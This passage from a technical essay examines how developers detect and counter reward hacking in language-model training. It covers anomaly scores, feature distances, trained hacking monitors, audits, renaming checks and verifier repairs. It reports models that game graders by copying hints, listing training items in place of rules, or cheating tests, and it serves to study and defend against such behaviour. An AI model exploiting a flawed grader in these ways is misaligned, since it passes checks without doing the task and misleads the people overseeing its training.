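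Text is discrete, so relabeling each possible text leaves its probability unchanged. But developers still have to decide which texts count as the same outcome. In the four-program example, suppose the ordinary correct program, A, has 1,000 equally likely versions that differ only in their variable names. Each version has a probability of 0.05%, compared with 0.1% for the exploit, D. If the anomaly score is based on the exact text, every version of A scores higher (7.6 nats) than D (6.9 nats), even though the reference policy writes A half the time.

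Taking the ratio of two densities removes the dependence on units, because a relabeling divides both by the same $|f'(x)|$, which cancels. FORM's reward, the KL penalty and the ideal discriminator all depend on such ratios, so measuring speed instead of time wouldn't affect them, though leaving information out of the description still would.

An anomaly detector can also use a ratio, but this requires a second density for the anomalies. Le Lan and Dinh point out that choosing one means guessing explicitly what the anomalies look like. Ordinary density scoring also relies on a guess, because it is equivalent to assuming that anomalies are spread evenly across whatever scale the designer chose.

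### Distances inside a reward model

Recent work on reward hacking often describes responses by a reward model's internal features rather than by their words. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains the appeal of this approach by noting that watching for particular faults, such as excessive length, leaves researchers dealing with one new fault after another.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, trained a reward model with an *information bottleneck*. The model compresses each response into a vector of features $s$, and training discourages it from keeping information that doesn't help predict people's preferences. They then compared the features of responses before and after reinforcement learning using the *Mahalanobis distance*,

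$$D(s)=\sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)},$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the features before reinforcement learning. A deviation counts for more in a direction where ordinary responses vary little. If those features follow a bell curve, $-\log p(s)$ equals $D^2/2$ plus a constant, so ranking responses by distance is the same as ranking them by anomaly score.

Across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that GPT-4 labeled as reward hacking lay much farther from the reference than other responses. This result depended on both the description and the distance measure. In the features of a standard reward model, outliers did not reliably indicate hacking. Even with the bottleneck, the straight-line distances of hacked and normal responses overlapped heavily.

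Miao and colleagues also used the distance as a penalty and compared it with a KL penalty, using the same kind of reward model for both. GPT-4 judged the responses. On prompts about helpfulness, the distance penalty won 51% to 62% of comparisons and lost 13% to 17%, depending on the language model. On prompts about harmlessness, it won 30% to 33% and lost 24% to 28%. The advantage was larger on the helpfulness prompts even though they were less prone to hacking, which suggests that the distance penalty helped mainly by leaving the policy freer to improve.

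To detect hacking, Miao and colleagues flag a response if its distance from the center of the reference data is so large that a bell curve would produce it less than 1% of the time. If the reference features follow that curve, the test will wrongly flag 1% of ordinary responses. But they first discard reference responses far from the center so that the rest fit the curve better, so the test may wrongly flag more than 1% of all ordinary responses.

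There is reason to expect the rate for unusual good responses to be high. The reward model computes its score from the features alone, so a response that scores higher than almost all ordinary responses must have features that ordinary responses almost never have. This is true whether the response exploits a flaw in the reward model or deserves its high score. The experiment is also weaker evidence about unfamiliar exploits, because GPT-4 checked for known faults such as excessive caution, irrelevance and repetition.

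### Penalizing unfamiliar features

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured how unfamiliar a response is without using a density model. They trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on typical responses, then used its prediction error as an anomaly score. The network should predict poorly on responses unlike those it trained on.

They tested this by drawing up to 512 answers to each question from a 3-billion-parameter model and choosing one by the reward model's score, by familiarity, or by a combination of the two. The table shows each method's accuracy with 512 answers. They had trained the prediction network only on responses to the school mathematics questions.

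| Questions | Reward model alone | Familiarity alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| Varied reasoning (BigBench-Hard) | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

The familiarity score helped on all three sets of questions, and on the two harder sets it worked better without the reward model. This is good evidence that the score filters out answers that exploit a weak reward model.

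Accuracy depended heavily on which features the network predicted. With the best weighting, predicting the reward model's features gave 81.0% accuracy on school mathematics, while predicting a random network's features with the same weighting gave 74.9%. Larger versions of the predicting network had about half the prediction error of the smaller ones, but their accuracy was lower, at 78% to 80% compared with 81% to 82%.

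Part of the benefit seems to come from formatting. In one example, a long wrong answer ignored the required format. The reward model ranked it first out of 1,000, and the combined score moved it to 996th. In another, a short correct answer in the right format rose from 976th to first. A correct answer in an unusual format might fall just as far.

Yu and colleagues argue that penalties on a whole distribution are too cautious because they block answers that are slightly unusual but better. Their own score could have the same fault. School mathematics questions rarely require an original method, so high accuracy on them doesn't show that the score would avoid penalizing a good new one.

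### When closeness and safety come apart

Other results suggest that distance from a reference is a poor measure of danger on its own. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) penalizes responses outside the distribution on which the reward is reliable, and reports that this prevented over-optimization even at large KL divergences. A policy can apparently be far from the reference under one description of its behavior and still be within a safe range under another.

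Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report the opposite mismatch. They trained three versions of a model with DPO, each with a different penalty weight, then trained each version further on the average score of three reward models. With a heavier DPO penalty, responses were closer to the reward models' training data in feature space, but the reward models' scores for those responses differed more, and the measure of reward hacking rose from 31 to 146.

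This evidence is weak because it comes from only three settings, the gap the measure is based on was negative for most of training, and elsewhere the paper describes the responses as farther from the training data rather than closer. At most, the result is a reason to check whether feature distance tracks reward errors before relying on it.

A description can also change during training. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) finds that a policy's internal features differ between hacked and normal responses, but that the features for the same response also shift substantially between training steps. A distance measured in the policy's own features could therefore grow even if its responses stayed the same. Miao et al. and Yu et al. avoid this by taking features from a frozen reward model.

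### Choosing features with examples of the exploit

Developers who know what kind of exploit to expect can use that knowledge to choose the description. *IR³* (2026) starts from examples of hacking and looks for features that contribute unusually strongly to their reward. It selects features whose contribution is more than two standard deviations above the usual level, partly to avoid flagging natural variation.

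In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) trained a monitor for reward hacking before the hacking began. They had another language model write examples of three cases: using an exploit, considering one but solving the problem honestly, and never considering one. They ran these texts through a coding model that rarely hacked and trained the monitor on the model's internal states. They then used the monitor unchanged on a version of the coding model that had learned to hack through reinforcement learning.

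Out of 553 responses, the monitor flagged all those that the researchers' rules labeled as hacked, plus 14 others. Ten of those 14 contained passages that an AI judge linked to hacking. One response, for instance, contained a plan to cheat but ended before any code. A randomly chosen hacking token scored higher than a randomly chosen non-hacking one 99.5% of the time.

This tests for exploits much more directly than an anomaly score does, because its training examples separate cheating from honest work. However, someone has to describe the exploit in advance. The researchers knew what to include because the coding model's instructions listed the grader's flaws. An anomaly score needs no such list, which is its main advantage against exploits nobody has thought of.

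### Testing a description

Developers can compare descriptions for a task using three sets of responses: ordinary good ones, exploits, and good ones that the reference policy rarely produces. For programming, the third set could consist of unusual programs that pass much stricter tests than those used in training. For each description, developers would set the threshold to flag 1% of the ordinary good responses, then count how many responses it flags in each of the other two sets.

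A description that flags 90% of exploits would be a useful basis for a penalty if it flagged only 5% of unusual good programs, but if it flagged 90% of those too, it would be measuring only rarity. Developers need to test about 300 unusual good programs, with none flagged, to be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is below 1%. They should also keep some kinds of exploit out of the data used to choose the description, because otherwise they are testing only whether it catches exploits they already know.

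They then need to repeat the comparison after training a policy against the score. Reinforcement learning may favor exploits that look ordinary in the chosen description, so a score that separated the sets before training may no longer separate them.

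## Telling a discovery from an exploit

A score that separates exploits from unusual good work has to measure something besides rarity. In the four-program example, the novel correct program, C, and the exploit, D, both pass the tests and earn a proxy reward of 1, and the reference policy writes each with probability 0.001. If a penalty $g(r,p)$ depends only on a program's proxy reward $r$ and its reference probability $p$, then C and D both get the penalty $g(1,\,0.001)$, whatever the function $g$ is.

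A more elaborate function doesn't help, because it starts from the same two inputs. Randomness doesn't help either, because a rule that penalizes D in 90% of cases also penalizes C in 90% of cases.

Sometimes the rewards differ. With the faulty grader, D earns 2 and C earns 1, so designers could adopt a rule that treats any reward above 1 as suspicious. But the rule would also penalize a better program whose correct reward was 2. It is safe only if designers already know that no program can earn more than 1 without exploiting the grader, and they can't learn that from the two rewards.

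### What the training record leaves open

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that even a complete record of training, with every prompt, response, reward and gradient, can't guarantee a way to tell exploits from correct answers. The proof assumes that the verifier accepts every correct response and may also accept some wrong ones.

If the verifier gives the same rewards when every passing response is correct as when some are exploits, training makes the same updates and leaves the same record in both cases. An alarm based on that record therefore goes off equally often whether or not there are exploits.

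Knowing that some passing responses are exploits doesn't reveal which ones. Any division of the passing responses into correct answers and exploits fits the record equally well with the two groups swapped, so a guess about a particular response is right under one division and wrong under the other. For the same reason, no change to training is guaranteed to make exploits rarer, because a change that does so under one division makes correct answers rarer under the other.

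A KL penalty has the same problem, since it depends only on the policy and the reference. It does limit how much the probability of exploits can change. If $H$ is the set of exploits and the policy's KL divergence from the reference is $K$ nats, Pinsker's inequality gives

$$\bigl|\pi(H)-\pi_{\text{ref}}(H)\bigr|\le\sqrt{K/2}.$$

Suppose the reference policy writes exploits 0.1% of the time. A policy that diverges from it by 0.02 nats can change that rate by at most 10 percentage points, so it writes exploits at most 10.1% of the time. The same limit applies to novel correct programs, and either rate may rise or fall within it. At 2 nats the limit is 100 percentage points, so it no longer constrains either rate.

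These are worst-case results. The record includes the full text of each response, and someone who understands the task can often read the text and see what went wrong. That knowledge rules out some of the divisions the proof relies on. But the record doesn't show how the text relates to correctness, and grading more responses with the same verifier doesn't add that information.

Audits can tell a discovery from an exploit. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* tests them on a digit-replacement task that a model could pass by copying a hint. A small language model started from a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and failures. After ordinary training, 99.4% of its answers passed, but only 2.2% were correct.

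To fix this, the researchers audited some or all of the passing answers and computed an update that makes the exploits among them less likely. They removed the part of this update that would change the pass rate, so any probability that exploits lost went to correct answers. When they audited every passing answer, 97.2% of the final answers were correct, compared with 95.2% when they audited a quarter. Conditions here favored partial auditing, because every exploit was a copied hint and lessons from one could carry over to the others.

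### Training as a filter

Even without audits, the formula for the optimal policy predicts how common exploits will become. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, apply it to a verifier that gives only 0 or 1. Passing answers all earn the same reward, so by the ratio result they keep their relative probabilities, and exploits keep their share of the passing answers:

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{exploit})}{\pi^*(\text{pass})}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{exploit})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{pass})}.$$

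Training therefore acts as a filter, whatever the value of $\beta$, but exploits can still become much more common overall. If 10% of the reference's answers to a prompt pass and 30% of those are exploits, exploits make up 3% of its answers. A policy trained until it always passes would produce exploits 30% of the time.

Real training can change this share, because a network uses the same parameters for many prompts. Li and colleagues demonstrated this with a tiny network that answered 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. They varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer while keeping the number of verifier errors constant.

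| | Share of exploits among passing answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.8% | 44% |
| After training, each wrong answer passes on one problem | 2.5% | 97% |
| After training, one wrong answer passes on all problems | 16.0% | 84% |

When a wrong answer passes on one problem but fails on the others, training on the failures makes the network less likely to give it on any problem. This suppression disappeared when each problem had its own copy of the network, which is strong evidence that shared learning caused it. Training doesn't suppress a wrong answer that passes on every problem, because there are no failures to learn from.

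The increase to 16.0% is uncertain, because the ten runs ended anywhere from 2% to 56%. But tripling the learning rate raised the share in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. At still higher learning rates, even exploits that worked on only one problem became more common.

This was a toy setting with about 100,000 parameters, and the researchers planted the exploits themselves. The mechanism also gives no general way to identify exploits. A good new method that works on many problems would presumably spread for the same reason as an equally broad exploit, so rapid growth during training isn't evidence of cheating.

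### Reviewing flagged outputs

Suppose a policy produces 100,000 outputs, of which 200 are novel and correct and 50 are exploits. An anomaly detector flags 90% of each group and 1% of everything else.

| Kind of output | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Novel and correct | 200 | 180 |
| Exploit | 50 | 45 |
| Everything else | 99,750 | about 998 |
| Total | 100,000 | about 1,223 |

Penalizing all 1,223 flagged outputs would stop 45 exploits but also 180 good new outputs (discoveries). There are four discoveries for every exploit both before and after flagging, so the detector hasn't helped to separate them. A real detector may do worse, since its ranking can depend on the units of measurement.

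The flag is still useful for deciding which outputs to check. A random sample of 1,223 outputs would contain about 0.6 exploits on average, while the 1,223 flagged outputs contain 45. If the review is accurate, checking the flagged outputs stops the same 45 exploits as the penalty and keeps all the discoveries.

Developers can reduce this number by skipping flagged outputs that fail the tests, since those earn no reward. If half of the ordinary flagged outputs fail, about 724 remain to check.

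Whether the review is worth the effort depends on the task. Leaving aside the ordinary outputs, reviewing is better than penalizing every flagged output if a discovery is worth more than about seven checks (1,223 divided by 180), and better than doing nothing if preventing an exploit is worth more than about 27 checks.

### A second, independent check

For some tasks, developers can automate the review. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave language models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a rule that explained the directions. A correct answer might be that trains with a red car go east. But the usual verifier checks only whether the answer gets each train's direction right, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name.

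Their second check renames the trains and tests the same answer again. A rule about red cars still works, while a list of the old names fails. The check doesn't depend on how common the answer is, so a correct rule that nobody had thought of would also pass.

GPT-5-mini produced no such lists at its lowest reasoning setting, 32 at the medium setting and 84 at the highest. Across all the models tested, 458 of the 498 lists came from the harder half of the difficulty levels. Helff and colleagues also trained two identical models, changing only the verifier. A gap between the two checks opened and kept growing with the usual verifier, but stayed near zero when renaming was built into the reward.

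The test works because the rule doesn't depend on the trains' names, so a correct answer should stay correct when developers change the names. Helff and colleagues studied only this kind of puzzle, and many tasks have no similarly obvious change to make.

A more common second check is a larger set of tests, but failing it doesn't prove that an answer is wrong. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a small coding model on short programming tasks with about three tests each, then ran its passing programs against roughly 100 additional tests per task. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the additional ones, and found that only 47.6% were wrong. Many of the others failed because of faulty tests, invalid inputs or time limits.

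Zhang reached that figure only after several attempts, lowering the estimate from an initial 68.8% by revising the rules for what counted as a wrong program. The tests could also miss exploits. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming, found that some programs passed its own hidden tests without solving the problem, and that some honest attempts failed them.

AI judges can consider more than a test result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a judge that examined the code and the verifier whenever a submission passed the tests. If the judge concluded that the submission had passed by cheating, the submission received no reward. Other judges looked for hidden tests of requirements that weren't in the task, which could make a correct answer fail.

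A second check adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first, and an AI judge may share the policy's misunderstandings. In a small exploratory experiment, Zhang found that two frontier models were poor at recognizing when their own programs were wrong despite having passed the original tests.

### Varying the penalty weight

Developers can also train several copies of a model with different values of $\beta$ and measure the true reward of each by carefully auditing a sample of its outputs. The table shows the result for the four programs, assuming training reaches the optimum. The sound grader gives A, C and D a reward of 1 each, and the faulty one gives D a reward of 2.

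| β | Sound grader: proxy reward | Sound grader: truly correct | Faulty grader: proxy reward | Faulty grader: truly correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 88.0% | 0.90 | 87.0% |
| 0.32 | 0.96 | 95.6% | 1.00 | 91.8% |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 99.8% | 1.98 | 2.2% |

Lowering $\beta$ raises the proxy reward under both graders, but the audits show that true reward keeps rising with the sound grader and collapses with the faulty one. D still passes the sound grader, so "sound" here means only that D earns no extra reward.

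The sweep tests whether a lighter penalty improves results overall, but it can easily miss discoveries. C never exceeds 0.2% of the outputs in this table, so eliminating it would barely change the average. Developers would have to count novel correct outputs separately, and a sample of 1,000 might contain only one or two.

In real sweeps, a lighter penalty can also work better even when the verifier has flaws. In Li and colleagues' multiplication task, where the verifier accepted some wrong answers, each on a single problem, raising $\beta$ to 0.3 lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The heavier penalty preserved exploits that training would otherwise have suppressed. In Zhao and colleagues' programming puzzles, by contrast, an ordinary KL penalty eliminated hacking.

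The best weight for one task is therefore only weak evidence of the best weight for another. A sweep also needs several runs at each weight, because results can vary as widely as they did across Li and colleagues' ten runs.

### Removing the suspected flaw

If developers suspect a particular flaw, they can fix it and see whether the behavior still earns its reward. In the four-program example, they could move the tests to a separate environment where the program can't detect them. D would then fail and C would still pass. Rescoring saved outputs this way takes little compute because it needs no new training.

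Fixing the flaw and training again shows how much the flaw affected what the model learned. Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on the same 250 tasks, one with the original tests and one with the additional tests, and repeated the comparison five times. The original tests gave 8.4 percentage points more reward during training. Yet on new tasks, the copy trained with them scored only 0.2 points lower, and the difference is unlikely to exceed 0.75 points.

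The share of rewarded programs that failed the additional tests stayed roughly constant during training, and the untrained model already made the same kinds of mistakes. Both findings fit the filter result. In this case, the flaw inflated the measured reward much more than it harmed the model. But the runs were short, the models were small, and the mistakes were ordinary programming errors, so these results don't show that a more capable model would ignore a deliberate exploit.

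Which flaw developers remove can matter more than how many errors they remove. Li and colleagues compared two ways of repairing a verifier, each of which eliminated 64 wrongly accepted answers. One repair blocked a single answer that had passed on every problem, and the other blocked a different answer for each problem. Blocking the single answer led to higher accuracy than the other repair, by 38 percentage points at the higher of two learning rates and 8 points at the lower. The proxy reward was at least 97% after either repair, so it wouldn't have revealed the difference.

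Developers can also look for flaws in the verifier before training starts, when fixing them takes the least work. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes *fuzzing* it, which means feeding it many generated answers to find wrong ones that it accepts. Fuzzing can't prove that no flaws remain.

When the reward has no simple bug to fix, people's judgments can help repair it. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) train a policy on the flawed reward and have an evaluator compare its behavior with a reference policy's. Where the reward and the evaluator rank a pair differently, they learn a correction, mainly by lowering the reward of the behavior the evaluator judged worse. They then retrain the policy and repeat the process.

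This method uses the reference to find useful comparisons instead of penalizing every difference from it. If a new behavior is better and both the reward and the evaluator prefer it, the method tries to leave that behavior's reward unchanged. It matched or outperformed the alternatives that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested on a set of reward-hacking tasks. But the experiments simulated the evaluator's judgments from the true reward, and a person who mistook an exploit for a discovery would train the method to keep the exploit.

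*IR³* instead removes the features it links to known exploits from a reconstructed reward, then trains the model further. It reports that this reduces hacking while keeping the model's capabilities within 3% of the original. However, fixing a known flaw can leave unknown ones in place.

### A discovery that is quick to verify

In July 2026, an AI system helped find a mathematical result that was very hard to discover but easy to check. The *Jacobian conjecture* concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. A map's Jacobian determinant describes how it stretches volume near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can reverse the original.

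The counterexample takes three numbers $x$, $y$ and $z$ and gives three numbers back:

$$\begin{aligned}
F_1&=(1+xy)^3z+y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy),\\
F_2&=y+3x(1+xy)^2z+3xy^2(4+3xy),\\
F_3&=2x-3x^2y-x^3z.
\end{aligned}$$

The map's determinant is −2 everywhere, so the conjecture implies that the map is reversible. But the inputs $(0,0,-\tfrac14)$, $(1,-\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})$ and $(-1,\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})$ all give the output $(-\tfrac14,0,0)$. A reversible map can't give the same output for different inputs, so the conjecture is false in three dimensions. Adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged extends the result to every higher dimension. The two-dimensional case remains open.

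Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the map with the company's model Claude Fable 5 and announced it in a social media post, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) why the map looks so surprising. A determinant built from polynomials of this size could have 1,329 non-constant terms, all of which must vanish. Tao considers it highly unlikely that a brute-force search would find such a map, but says that verifying it is extremely quick.

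Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the result with the proof assistant Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the day of the announcement. Besides checking the arithmetic, they proved that the formulas used for the determinant are the map's derivatives and that the map has no polynomial inverse. These additional proofs matter because even a perfect proof checker can accept an answer to the wrong question if someone misstates the problem.

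A model trained on earlier mathematical writing would presumably give this map a tiny probability, as it would almost any other complicated map. That probability doesn't help developers judge whether the map works, but a short calculation does. For problems like this, developers can let a model search far from familiar answers and rely on a calculation to check what it finds.

Much important work has no such check. A new pandemic lockdown policy might look promising in a simulator, but the simulator is a proxy, and the real effects may take months to appear. Even then, nobody can rerun the same outbreak under the old policy for comparison. Experts can review the policy, but a good but unusual policy and one that exploits an error in the simulator may both convince them.

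Laidlaw and colleagues' lower bound on true reward can certify some improvements near the reference policy without such a check, but it can't certify one as rare as C. A small trial may provide better evidence if failure would cause limited harm. When checks are this slow and expensive, the comparison in the audit example can reverse. If each check costs more than about a seventh of what a discovery is worth, penalizing every flagged output loses less value than reviewing them all, even though it sacrifices 180 good outputs.
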